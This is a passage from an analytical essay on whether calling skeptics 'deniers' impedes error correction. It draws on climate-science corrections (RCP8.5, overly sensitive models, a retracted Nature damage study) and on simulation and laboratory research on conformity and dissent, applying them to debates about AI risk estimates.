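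In *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered that scholars had long used the term "denialism" and had applied it to climate. They added that they had not used "denier" in their methods or results. They had sorted people by their public statements because sorting by motive would have required guesswork. They also refused to call the whole unconvinced group "contrarians", since "blanket labeling could further polarize the discourse".

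Both sides thought careless labels could divide people, and they disagreed mainly about whether the study had used any. Neither side seems to have offered data on whether such labels do divide people. The study does show that researchers can do without "denier", since all its counts used "convinced" and "unconvinced".

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank in California, published a sharper reply to the claim that the term was well established. It argued that advocates and journalists coined "denier", like-minded scholars adopted it, and journalists then cited the scholars to justify using it. The writer admits that the word's origin is hard to trace. But Yampolskiy's borrowed definition of AI risk denial shows how easily a label can gain authority as people repeat it.

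Howarth and Sharman (2015), in *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, reviewed research on labels such as "alarmist", "skeptic" and "denier". They concluded that labels help people "isolate, exclude, ignore, and dismiss" others on every side, and draw attention away from why people hold their views. They argue from other people's research and don't establish how many people stopped listening to someone because of a label.

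Not all climate scientists approved of the word either. In 2012 the journal *Nature Climate Change* published "Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers", a paper about winning such people over. Kloor (2012), in *When a Science Journal Uses Loaded Language*, compared this to a public health expert writing about a healthy diet "for fatsos". Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, called the term "unnecessarily inflammatory". Betts could say so in public, which suggests that climate scientists did not have to use the word to belong to the field.

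### What listeners hear

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *What inferences can be drawn from empirical evidence about the science-communication impact*, Dan Kahan, who studied how people form beliefs about risk, gave a more specific account of how the word might backfire. On some questions, a person's position becomes a sign of which group they belong to. Kahan cites experiments, some of them his own, in which people judged whether someone was an expert on such questions partly by whether that person seemed to be on their side. He thinks that when Bill Nye, a television science presenter, talks about "climate change deniers", many open-minded listeners will suspect Nye of disliking people like them, treat him as a partisan, and ignore the science.

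Kahan called this a conjecture and suggested testing it by showing a recording of Nye's remarks to half of a general sample and checking whether those viewers ended up more divided than the rest. The experiments Kahan cites support the idea that people trust experts who seem to be on their side, but not the claim that the word "denier" makes an expert seem hostile. Wood's null result gives some reason for doubt, although Wood's headline did not insult anyone in the audience.

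If Kahan is right, an AI researcher who talks about "deniers" on television would first damage their own credibility, and may lose the listeners who most needed persuading. The word would affect error correction less directly. An engineer who has decided that AI safety researchers are partisans is unlikely to write to them when one of their figures looks wrong.

### Heretics in the Australian press

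People can also take pride in a label. Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren (2015), in *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press*, analyzed 50 newspaper articles from 1990, 1997 and 2006, years when Australian papers often used the phrase "greenhouse sceptic". In 1990 journalists applied it to other people, including John Daly, a self-taught writer on climate who had called scientists "False Prophets" in his book. A scientific congress refused to let Daly present a paper because, as a senior scientist put it, "He's not a scientist". Skeptics called this gagging, and one writer asked whether the scientists had something to hide.

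By 1997 some skeptics had adopted the phrase for themselves. That year the journalist Ross Gelbspan published a book on the skeptics. Its publisher said oil and coal interests were paying scientists to pose as skeptics. The book was meant to discredit the skeptics, but parts of the Australian press complained of "greenhouse bullying."

The word "denier" had reached Australian newspapers by 2006, but skeptics did not adopt it. The columnist Christopher Pearson protested that it turned them into "the moral equivalent of anti-Semites", because it recalled Holocaust denial. Skeptics' protests had little effect, and by 2013 "climate denier" was becoming more common in the English-language press than almost every other label except "climate sceptic".

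The articles suggest how attacks on skeptics can help them. Skeptics who see themselves as heretics persecuted by a cult can treat every insult as confirmation, much as members of the echo chambers Nguyen describes do. But "denier" cannot have started this self-image, because Daly was already writing about false prophets and a "Cult of Experts" in 1989. The study also didn't measure whether the articles changed readers' minds. Jaspal and colleagues interpreted themes in a small set of articles they chose because they contained "greenhouse sceptic".

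### A critic who changed the subject

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, may be the best-documented case of someone who was called a denier and was also right about an error. Pielke accepts that humans are changing the climate and has supported a carbon tax, but he found little evidence that hurricanes, floods, tornadoes or droughts had become more frequent or intense. In 2010 the magazine *Foreign Policy* included him in a guide to climate skeptics, a choice Kloor thought absurd (*Climate Fun House Mirror*). Pielke (2016) recalled in the *Wall Street Journal* that, according to the guide, some people called him a denier for "questioning certain graphs presented in IPCC reports".

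By Pielke's account, at least one of those graphs deserved questioning. It appeared in the IPCC's 2007 report and seemed to show that rising temperatures were driving up the cost of disasters. Robert Muir-Wood, the insurance industry scientist behind it, later said in a debate with Pielke that he had included it because he expected future research to find such a link. Muir-Wood's own study, published in 2008, reported "insufficient evidence" for one. Pielke says the IPCC never acknowledged the mistake but got the science right in later reports. If so, the IPCC changed its estimate without admitting that the critic had a point, an outcome Ruth would probably accept.

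Pielke faced other consequences for his views. In 2014 he wrote an article on disaster costs for the website FiveThirtyEight, and the reaction was so hostile that he left within months. A staff member at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, later took credit for his departure in an email to a donor. In 2015 a congressman asked Pielke's university for records of his funding, and the university replied that none had come from fossil fuel companies. By 2016 he had moved to other topics, because studying climate had become "decidedly less fun".

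Critics of the label worry about departures like this one. But this is one man's account of a long fight in which the word "denier" played a small part. A think tank's campaign, a critical essay on the White House website and a letter from Congress would discourage most people even if nobody called them deniers. Pielke had tenure, which made him hard to force out, and he was publishing on climate again within five years, but a researcher on a one-year grant might not have come back.

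The word also spread to people with even less in common with those who reject climate science. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate McCarthyism Part 2* accuses Joe Romm, an influential climate blogger, of using "denier" for people who wanted strong climate policies but different ones from his. The institute was feuding with Romm, so it is hardly neutral, but its complaint resembles what happened to "AI denialism".

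### A worst case that people took for a forecast

Climate scientists can't know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they run their models on several scenarios. In RCP8.5, a scenario from 2011, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises about fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) says researchers chose it as a worst case, from around the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy. But energy modelers and climate scientists communicated poorly, and many people presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed.

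In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for such a future. Two years later Ritchie and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather wrote that business as usual now meant 3°C of warming, rather than 4 or 5. Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should stop treating the worst case as the likeliest one. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), Pielke and Ritchie described the episode as a failure of self-correction and called the misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity.

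Ritchie therefore made similar criticisms with both Hausfather, a mainstream climate scientist, and Pielke, whom people had called a denier. The comparison is imperfect because the essay with Pielke was also much more accusatory. The magazine printed several replies under the title *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, called the essay "wildly off base" and argued that RCP8.5 accurately described a world without climate policy. Kate Marvel, a climate scientist, agreed that colleagues should stop calling RCP8.5 business as usual, but was "saddened and confused" by the charge about integrity. She argued that researchers can learn from an unrealistic scenario, just as they learn from suddenly quadrupling carbon dioxide in a model. A group from NASA conceded that "business as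 usual" was poorly defined but rejected most of the essay's other claims.

Nobody in these replies called Pielke or Ritchie a denier, and two of the three letters accepted part of their argument. The accusation of misconduct angered the scientists most, and it gave them something to argue about besides coal. Marvel also worried that much of the criticism of RCP8.5 was in bad faith. Ruth's colleagues might hesitate to publish her correction for the same reason.

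In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped the one with the highest emissions. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. They cited Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's 2017 paper and the *Nature* article, but no paper with Pielke as lead author. His reputation may have reduced the credit he received, or they may have cited the people who made the point first.

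The misuse Marvel feared did happen. President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, pointed out that the IPCC doesn't develop the scenarios and had not said this. The researchers retired RCP8.5 even though a 2025 White House order had already cited it as an example of misleading science.

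How long the correction took depends on when one thinks the mistake began. Van Vuuren and colleagues write as if the scenario was plausible until later events made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions "may never have been particularly plausible", in which case the error lasted 15 years. The correction came nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's 2017 paper, which climate scientists largely ignored, according to AEI's *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past and Why It Matters*. If they did ignore it, the label "denier" is a poor explanation, because neither Ritchie nor Dowlatabadi appears to have been called one at the time.

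Slow updates are a better explanation for why a scenario can stay in use for years after many researchers have stopped believing in it. Climate modelers replace their scenarios only once every several years, and the previous round ran from the first emissions data in 2015 to the final climate model runs in 2020. The NASA group noted that many of the people who build the scenarios are unfunded volunteers.

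The argument continues. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke reported in July that the new highest scenario has less than half the carbon dioxide of RCP8.5. By September, in *Fool Us Once* (2026), he was accusing Hausfather of using the new scenario to covertly bring back RCP8.5.

### Models that ran too hot

A second error concerned climate sensitivity, the warming expected if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. For decades most models had put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. By May 2020 about 40 new models were ready, and at least 14 gave more than 4.5°C, according to *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting* (Harvey, 2020). The highest gave 5.6°C.

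Other researchers were already testing them. Jiang Zhu of the University of Michigan and two colleagues ran one of the most sensitive models on a warm period about 50 million years ago. Sediments and fossils show roughly how warm it was, and the model made it far too hot. Another study found that some of the new models also exaggerated the warming of recent decades. Hausfather warned that some people would respond to the models by predicting the end of the world and others by calling all of them "bogus", but researchers still published their doubts.

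The IPCC's next major report adjusted for the problem. Depending on the scenario, it projected 15% to 29% less further warming by 2100 than a simple average of the new models. But in 2022 a group of climate scientists warned in *Nature*, and in Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), that many studies of floods, crops and heat waves still gave every model equal weight. They suggested leaving out the roughly 40% of models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide was outside the likely range.

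The main estimate changed within about two years, but people kept using the old average in other work. Climate researchers raised the problem, and there is no sign that anyone had called them deniers.

The correction may itself have gone too far. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low* (2025) describes a study in *Science* which found that models with low sensitivity don't match satellite measurements of the heat the planet is gaining. In August 2026 IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official* reported research concluding that the models had not been too hot, because the decades used to judge them had been unusually cool. Yet *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's* (2026) supports the middle of the range.

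Scientists first lowered their estimates of climate sensitivity, within a couple of years, and are still arguing about whether to raise them again. If fear of being called a denier had distorted this research, they should have been slower to lower the estimates than to raise them.

### A problem with Uzbekistan

The third error involved the largest dollar figure. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by 2049. Central banks used the study widely, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

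Retraction Watch (2025) describes how two critiques discredited the study. In August 2025 *Nature* published the first, which noted that the study implied a world economy 62% smaller in 2100, about three times the loss in earlier estimates. The critics traced the difference to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Without Uzbekistan, the result was close to earlier work. A week later Christof Schötz argued in the second critique that the study had understated its uncertainty and that its results were not statistically significant once corrected. Schötz worked at the Technical University of Munich and at the Potsdam Institute, where he was a colleague of the people he was criticizing.

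The three researchers broadly accepted the criticism and revised their estimate of lost income from 19% to 17%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The retraction came less than four months after the first published critique but almost 20 months after the paper appeared. Schötz says the revision still doesn't fix the problem he raised.

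Most of the delay may have come before the critiques were public. In *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, Pielke says *Nature* had known about the flaws for more than 18 months and that, as far as he knows, Gregory Hopper was the first to point them out. Hopper works for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. A network of central banks had used the Potsdam study in scenarios that test how well banks would withstand climate change, so Hopper's employer had an obvious interest in a lower damage estimate. Someone looking for manufactured doubt would have distrusted him and missed a real error.

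Even after the paper was retracted, the network kept its scenarios and asked users to "be aware" of the retraction. So error correction failed at its last step, which was to change the estimate.

Pressure may have helped the original number spread, but that pressure didn't come from a label. Lint Barrage, an economist at ETH Zurich, told the *New York Times* that it can feel as if "there's an expectation of finding large estimates". A researcher who shares that expectation may not think to check the data for Uzbekistan.

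### What the corrections have in common

All three estimates were too high, or seemed so at the time, and people who point out errors of this kind risk being called deniers. Scientists corrected the estimates anyway, so the word did not stop error correction in the climate debate. The delays in correction have more ordinary causes, such as slow modeling cycles, journals' procedures and users who keep relying on old estimates.

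The word may still have affected who could correct mistakes. Hausfather, Schötz and Zhu were hard to dismiss because their colleagues already accepted them. Pielke's criticism of RCP8.5 got a hearing, but he was one of several people making it. A community can manage without its disreputable critics as long as reputable ones notice the same mistakes. If the only people to notice the coal problem had been called "deniers", it might have taken longer to fix, though we can't tell from these cases how much longer.

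These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that someone found and corrected. If the label had silenced the only person who knew about a fourth mistake, that mistake would still be in the literature and missing from this report.

### Pressure from the other side

Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Seepage* that skeptics made climate scientists too cautious, and that their talking points influenced even scientists who knew them to be false. They propose three ways this could happen. Scientists who are tired of being called alarmists may understate their findings to avoid fitting the stereotype (stereotype threat). They may overestimate how many people share the skeptics' views, because the skeptics are loud (pluralistic ignorance). And they may assume that the talking points sway other people but not themselves, and so fail to guard against them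 (the third-person effect).

Their main example is a period of about 15 years in which surface temperatures seemed to rise more slowly. Skeptics said global warming had stopped, and many scientists began writing about a "pause" or "hiatus", although Lewandowsky and colleagues did not think the data justified treating the period as unusual. In the University of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, Lewandowsky said that contrarian claims had led scientists to "overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge".

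If this is right, fear of being called "alarmist" pushed some climate scientists toward the less embarrassing answer, and the public got an estimate that was too low. Critics of "denier" fear that label will have the same effect on people like Ruth. It would also mean that a community can listen to its opponents too much. That is a point in favor of labels, because a researcher who thinks of the "pause" as a denier's talking point may be less likely to repeat it.

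But the evidence is weak. Lewandowsky called seepage "our hypothesis" in an interview with Sandhu. The three mechanisms are well known to psychologists, but the paper infers them from how climate scientists wrote about temperatures rather than measuring them in those scientists. Researchers may also have studied the slowdown out of interest, since short-term changes in the oceans are a real scientific problem. Climate scientists themselves disagreed about the paper. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World, that its results "strike a chord with me", while Betts, who had objected to "denier" three years earlier, wrote a long critique that Lewandowsky had to answer.

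Seepage and Barrage's remark about large estimates could both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. A scientist might soften a claim about temperature because skeptics are watching, while an economist might exaggerate a claim about damage because campaigners are watching. An AI researcher could face pressure to understate risks when talking to journalists and to overstate them when applying to a funder who worries about extinction.

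### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature measurements, satellite data, and traces of climates millions of years old. Zhu could use this record to find that a model made the distant past too hot, without needing anyone's approval. There is no comparable record of what happens when a civilization builds superintelligent machines. When people can't check an estimate against observations, they have to rely more on the reputation of whoever questions it, so a word that damages reputations could do more harm in AI than it did in climate science.

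The three cases fit this, although three is a small number. The Uzbekistan problem was in a public dataset, and *Nature* retracted the paper within four months of the first published critique. Correcting the hot models took about two years. Correcting RCP8.5 took nine years from the 2017 paper. RCP8.5 is the most like an estimate of AI risk, because it depends on what people will do over many decades. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and decline to give their scenarios probabilities. People who exchange p(doom) figures are attempting a kind of estimate that these climate scientists thought too uncertain to make.

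Researchers have also measured the consensus in climate science. Anderegg and his co-authors could sort scientists by their position on a fairly specific question, whether humans are changing the climate. Someone who uses the label "climate denier" can at least point to a well-tested conclusion that the other person rejects. Doubts about catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, were common in Field's survey of AI researchers, and a label that fits so many experts is much more likely to be applied to someone who is right.

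Climate science also has institutions that reopen questions on a schedule. The scenario designers held webinars, sent a draft to about 80 advisers and then invited open comments, so even a critic whom colleagues shunned could write in. They would have revised RCP8.5 eventually, however badly people treated Pielke. Estimates of extinction from AI mostly appear in interviews, surveys and forum posts, and nobody has the job of revising them. If Ruth's colleagues stop reading her posts, they may not learn of the error until one of them happens to check the release dates.

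## Whether groups judge worse when dissent is lost

The climate cases can't show how many mistakes go uncaught. But researchers have given simulated scientists and groups of students problems with known answers, taken away some of the disagreement, and checked how often the groups still got the answers right. None of these studies used the word "denier", but they suggest what a community loses when its doubters keep quiet, leave or go unheard.

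### Counting objections

Suppose an AI risk community of 100 people publishes an estimate. If the estimate is flawed, 30 members on average will see a reason to object. If it is sound, 10 will object anyway, because critics make mistakes too. Assume that members make up their minds independently and that the number of objections follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events. Then *k* objections favor "flawed" over "sound" by

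3^*k* × e^(−20) to 1.

The 3 is the ratio of 30 to 10, and the 20 is their difference. About 18 objections would not settle the question.

If the estimate is flawed and everyone speaks up, the community will hear roughly 30 objections. That many objections favor "flawed" by about 424,000 to 1, which should persuade almost anyone.

If nine in ten objectors keep quiet for fear of being called deniers, whether or not they are right, a flawed estimate might draw three objections on average and a sound one might draw one. Exactly three objections would then be only about 3.7 times as likely if the estimate is flawed as if it is sound. A member who was 80% confident in the estimate before hearing them would still think it slightly more likely to be sound than flawed.

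That member at least allows for the fact that some objections go unvoiced. In this example, forgetting this does far more damage than the missing objections do. Someone who forgets expects even a sound estimate to draw ten objections, sees only three, and concludes that the odds are about 18 million to 1 in the estimate's favor.

But the label may not silence everyone equally. Suppose it silences 90% of mistaken objectors and only 20% of correct ones. A flawed estimate would then draw 24 objections and a sound one would draw one. Hearing 24 objections would favor "flawed" by more than 10²³ to 1, which is much stronger evidence than with no label. Even if the label silenced two-thirds of the correct objectors, the evidence would still be stronger than with no label, because the remaining ten objections would favor "flawed" by about 1.2 million to 1.

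The opposite is also possible. If the label silences 90% of correct objectors and 20% of mistaken ones, a flawed estimate draws three objections and a sound one draws eight. Fewer objections would then suggest a flawed estimate, and members would be wrong to find a quiet forum reassuring.

Whether the label makes these communities judge worse therefore depends heavily on whom it silences, and nobody seems to have measured that. People with solid evidence may be more willing to put up with an insult. But careful people tend to be less certain, and a member whose friends and employer belong to the community has more to lose by dissenting than a stranger who enjoys an argument.

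Counting also has limits, because copied objections, like copied forecasts, add little evidence, and one decisive argument can outweigh any count. If Ruth posted her list of release dates, it would settle the matter even with the other 99 members disagreeing, because any of them could check it. Even with the favorable filter, which silences only 20% of correct objectors, the community would lose one such argument in five.

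### Forecasters who like to agree

Members of a real community watch each other's results for years and change what they do, rather than voting just once. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, simulated scientists who learn from each other this way but also prefer to do what their colleagues do.

The simulated scientists, or agents, choose repeatedly between two options, one of which is better. The options could be two methods of forecasting AI progress, where method A gives the right answer 50% of the time and method B 55%. The agents don't know these figures. Each starts with an invented track record for each method, made up of random numbers of successes and failures between zero and four. Then every round goes as follows:

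1. Each agent tries its chosen method five times.
2. It sees its own results and those of its neighbors, meaning the agents it has a connection to.
3. It adds these successes and failures to its records, and estimates how often each method works.
4. It chooses a method for the next round, partly by estimated success and partly by what its neighbors just did.

For the last step, the agent gives method A a score of

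(estimated success rate of A) + *k*(*a* − *b*),

where *a* neighbors used A in the previous round and *b* used B. It scores B the same way, with *a* and *b* swapped, and picks the higher score. The number *k* sets how much agents care about matching their neighbors.

Suppose an agent thinks A works 50% of the time and B 60%, and has six neighbors using A and three using B. If *k* is 0.0005, A scores 0.5015 and B scores 0.5985, so the agent uses B. If *k* is 0.1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3, so the agent uses A. It still believes B is better, but it no longer tests B, so its neighbors don't see the results that might have convinced them.

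Weatherall and O'Connor ran this model on random networks of ten agents. With no pressure to conform, 96% of the communities ended up agreeing on the better method, and raising the pressure, *k*, to 0.0005 made no real difference. At 0.1, only 55% ended up using the better method. Agents who care mostly about matching each other settle on a method almost at random. More options make this worse. With five methods, one better than the rest, communities found the best one more than 88% of the time when there was no pressure and 19% of the time when *k* was 0.5, about as often as if they had picked at random.

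Agreement in what agents did also stopped being a good guide to what they believed. When *k* was 1, all ten agents used the same method in 99% of the simulations, but they all thought it was the better one in only about 16%. In some cases, every member of a tightly connected subgroup knew that agents outside it were using a better method, but no member switched.

Conformity did less harm when one method was much better than the other, because misleading results were rarer and agents gave up more by following the crowd. Weatherall and O'Connor point to a laboratory study in which people conformed less when the researchers told them a task was important and paid them for correct answers. On hard tasks, though, importance made people conform more, presumably because they were unsure and looked to others for help. Estimating the risk from AI is important and hard, so its importance may not make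 people conform less.

### When a split lasts

Pressure to conform can also divide a community permanently, but only if the network contains cliques. Suppose the agents stand in a ring, each connected to the two beside it, with method A used in one half and method B in the other. An agent on the border has one neighbor using each method, so the pressures cancel and the agent follows the evidence. Since it sees results from both methods, it learns that B is better and switches if it was using A. The border then moves by one agent, and eventually everyone uses B.

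The result is different with two tight groups joined by a single connection. In the group using the worse method, the agent with that connection sees the other group's results and learns that the other method is better. But almost all of its neighbors use the worse method, so it does too, and the rest of its group never finds out. When the pressure to conform was strong enough, between 25% and 50% of simulations with this kind of network ended in a lasting split. Splits were more common when the methods were hard to tell apart and each round produced little data.

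An AI risk researcher who also works in a machine learning department could be in this agent's position. They may know exactly why their academic colleagues doubt a short timeline, but if they never act on that knowledge, their friends in the AI risk community learn nothing from it.

The effect of the pressure to conform also depends on where in the network it falls. With *k* at 0.1, ring networks ended up using the better method 87% of the time. Adding a central agent connected to everyone reduced that to 57%. The central agent has the most influence, but it also faces the most pressure because it has the most neighbors. Influence and pressure always go together in the model, but a well-known forecaster whom everyone copies might be secure enough to ignore the pressure, and could then spread a good idea quickly.

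Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that conformity can make a group more reliable. As Weatherall and O'Connor explain, the agents in that model see each other's opinions but not each other's evidence, so following the majority is a crude way of pooling what everyone knows. Agents who share their results don't need to do this. People who swap p(doom) figures without reasons are closer to the agents in Zollman's model, although the pooling works only if they formed their opinions independently.

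Weatherall and O'Connor also let agents sometimes ignore their neighbors and act on their own beliefs. Little changed when this was rare, but when it was common, good methods spread and splits became less likely. In networks where everyone was connected to everyone else, combining strong conformity with this independence improved results, because some agents kept using an unpopular method long enough for others to learn from it.

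The model differs from the use of "denier" in two ways. In the model, an agent who uses A among users of B feels the same pressure as one who uses B among users of A, while "denier" only discourages low estimates. Pressure in one direction should help if it happens to favor the truth, and otherwise do more harm than the pressure in the model. The agents also get clear results every round, unlike people who estimate the risk of extinction.

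### When hearing less helps

Someone defending labels could cite another simulation, in which groups did better when members knew less about each other's work. If that is true, ignoring skeptics may do no harm.

The simulation comes from Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. It begins with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think the new treatment is probably better try it. They are right, but each gets an unlucky result, one that has a 60% chance of occurring if the treatment is worse and a 40% chance if it is better. Once all four see both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment, and because using it teaches them nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. When the new treatment is better,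 both researchers would get this unlucky result 16% of the time.

Without hearing about the other's result, the most optimistic researcher would still have been 56% confident and would have tried again. Zollman found the same pattern in simulated networks of up to about a dozen agents. Rings were the most likely to reach the truth, and fully connected networks were the least likely. The fully connected networks were much faster, though, because good results spread through them as quickly as bad ones.

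Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this advantage depends on the problem being very hard. Zollman's two options had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten agents each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 agents, the ring reached the right answer in 100% of simulations and the fully connected network in 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

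AI risk might be one of the hard cases, since the community is small, the data are thin, and rival theories often make similar predictions for the next few years. Rosenstock and her colleagues are wary of matching real communities to models in this way, because nobody knows which communities resemble which model. They also think there are better remedies than telling people less. A group can ask for more data before it drops a theory, or include some people who are stubborn or curious enough to keep testing an unpopular one.

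Zollman's result gives little support to calling skeptics "deniers". Missing a colleague's discouraging result helped the group only because it kept someone working on the unpopular treatment, and calling that person a denier would give them a reason to stop. Letting people work on their own estimates for a while before showing them everyone else's would fit Zollman's model better.

*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) gives a simpler example that supports the same conclusion. People try to guess whether a bag contains more red marbles or more blue ones. Each privately draws three marbles and then announces a guess, having heard the earlier guesses. You might be fourth, with two blue marbles and one red, after three people have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the second person's guess is slight further evidence for red.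 The third would probably have said "red" whatever they drew, so you learn almost nothing from their guess. You say "red" as well, and so does everyone after you. The whole group could be wrong even if most of the marbles they drew were blue.

The group loses most of its information even though each person in the line reasons well and nobody fears an insult. When researchers ran this as an experiment, groups made roughly the mistakes the theory predicts. Some participants trusted their own draw over the crowd, which gave the people behind them new information. A skeptic who reports a private doubt similarly helps the group by adding information, and may do so even if the doubt turns out to be wrong.

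Disagreement can also last too long. In a later paper by Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, groups benefited from limited information and from members with extreme starting opinions, but groups with both did worse than groups with only one, because their members never agreed. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that mechanisms that keep scientists trying different approaches can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. A community that expects AI systems to become dangerous within a few years can't wait long for agreement.

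### Distrusting the evidence or hiding it

In the models so far, every agent takes its neighbors' results at face value, unlike people who have learned to expect bad arguments from "deniers". *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) comes closer to how such people behave by simulating agents who treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ greatly from their own. These agents gather real evidence and gain by being right, but they can still end up in two camps that permanently disagree.

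Distrust can divide agents even when all of them see each other's results. If distrust divides skeptics from the AI risk community, more contact may do little good, as in Nguyen's echo chambers. More contact might end the division if it came from conformity, which divides a network only when few connections link the groups.

Some people produce misleading evidence on purpose, and defenders of the label want protection from them. Coates, in *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, simulated the most extreme protection, which is to stop dissenting results from being published. Hiding dissent usually left scientists less likely to reach the truth, even when one agent was deliberately producing biased results. This is probably because the rule also removes honest dissenting results, which scientists need when most of them are wrong.

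The one advantage of hiding dissent was that scientists who reached the right answer reached it sooner. Coates suggests this could matter in an emergency such as a pandemic, when officials have to act quickly. Yampolskiy's argument about a hard takeoff is similar. It is strongest for a decision that can't wait, where the evidence already points clearly one way, and weakest for an estimate people will use for years. A label is milder than a ban on publication, so its harms and benefits should both be smaller.

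### Choosing a pilot

Simulated agents only follow the rules programmed into them. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested real groups. They designed the experiment so that disagreement itself could help a group even when every member was wrong.

Students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw all three of C's bad points and only three of the good ones. For each of the other candidates, they saw all four good points and only two of the bad ones. This made C look like the worst choice, and in a pretest only 9 of 83 students picked C. Among other students who saw everything, 62 of 71 did.

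Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group has enough information to find the right answer but no member can find it alone. Joshi's dam engineers, each of whom knew a different reason to worry, had this problem.

After the students had made their individual choices, the researchers put them into groups of three and asked each group to agree on a candidate. They analyzed 135 groups. All 19 groups whose members had received the full information chose C. The others did much worse, and their success depended on whether they disagreed at the start:

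| Members' first choices | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different candidates, one of them C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The middle row is the most surprising. These groups started with nobody who wanted C, the right answer, but found it because they talked more. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed from the start, the members told each other their choice without mentioning a single fact about the candidates. In the groups that disagreed, people defending the wrong candidates also mentioned good points about C.

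Mistaken critics were useful in this experiment, which complicates the arithmetic of counting objections. In that arithmetic, a mistaken objection was noise, and a label that silenced only mistaken critics would have been an improvement. But someone who wrongly believes that AI can never be dangerous might attack Ruth's timeline model for a bad reason, and a colleague who sets out to answer them might open the spreadsheet and notice the release dates.

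The effect of mistaken dissent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and 74% of the groups with it still chose the wrong pilot. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) found no benefit. Their groups solved a similar problem 12% of the time when the researchers tried to create disagreement and 24% of the time when they didn't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the attempt to create disagreement mostly failed, because at most 15 of the 57 groups had the pattern of opinions that Stasser and Titus intended. Schulz-Hardt's team avoided this problem by forming groups according to the choices students had made.

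That solution meant the assignment wasn't fully random. Each group with a supporter of C contained one of the few students who had picked C from incomplete information. Some of these students may have been better judges, in which case the 62% overstates how much a correct dissenter helps. This objection applies less to the comparison between the first two rows, since everyone in those groups started out wrong.

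The students also had reasons to listen that forum members lack. They had to reach a unanimous decision, and they knew that each of them held unique information and that a right answer existed. They also hadn't heard the same objection many times before. Spending an extra 11 minutes to choose a better pilot is worthwhile, but Mann's months of answering critics show that disagreement can take far longer. The experiment applies best to meetings where members know different things, such as when a funder's staff are deciding whether to trust a forecast.

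A later experiment suggests that disagreement is only part of what helps groups. In Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues' *Group-level integrative complexity*, with 12 groups of four students in each of its four conditions, dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives, but a different measure, pausing at intervals to review the discussion, helped them combine those perspectives. A community that welcomes every critic but never sums up what it has learned from them may get only part of the benefit.

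### Critics on assignment

If disagreement is useful, a community that doesn't welcome "deniers" might still hear the skeptics' arguments by asking one of its own members to make them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent years testing whether this works.

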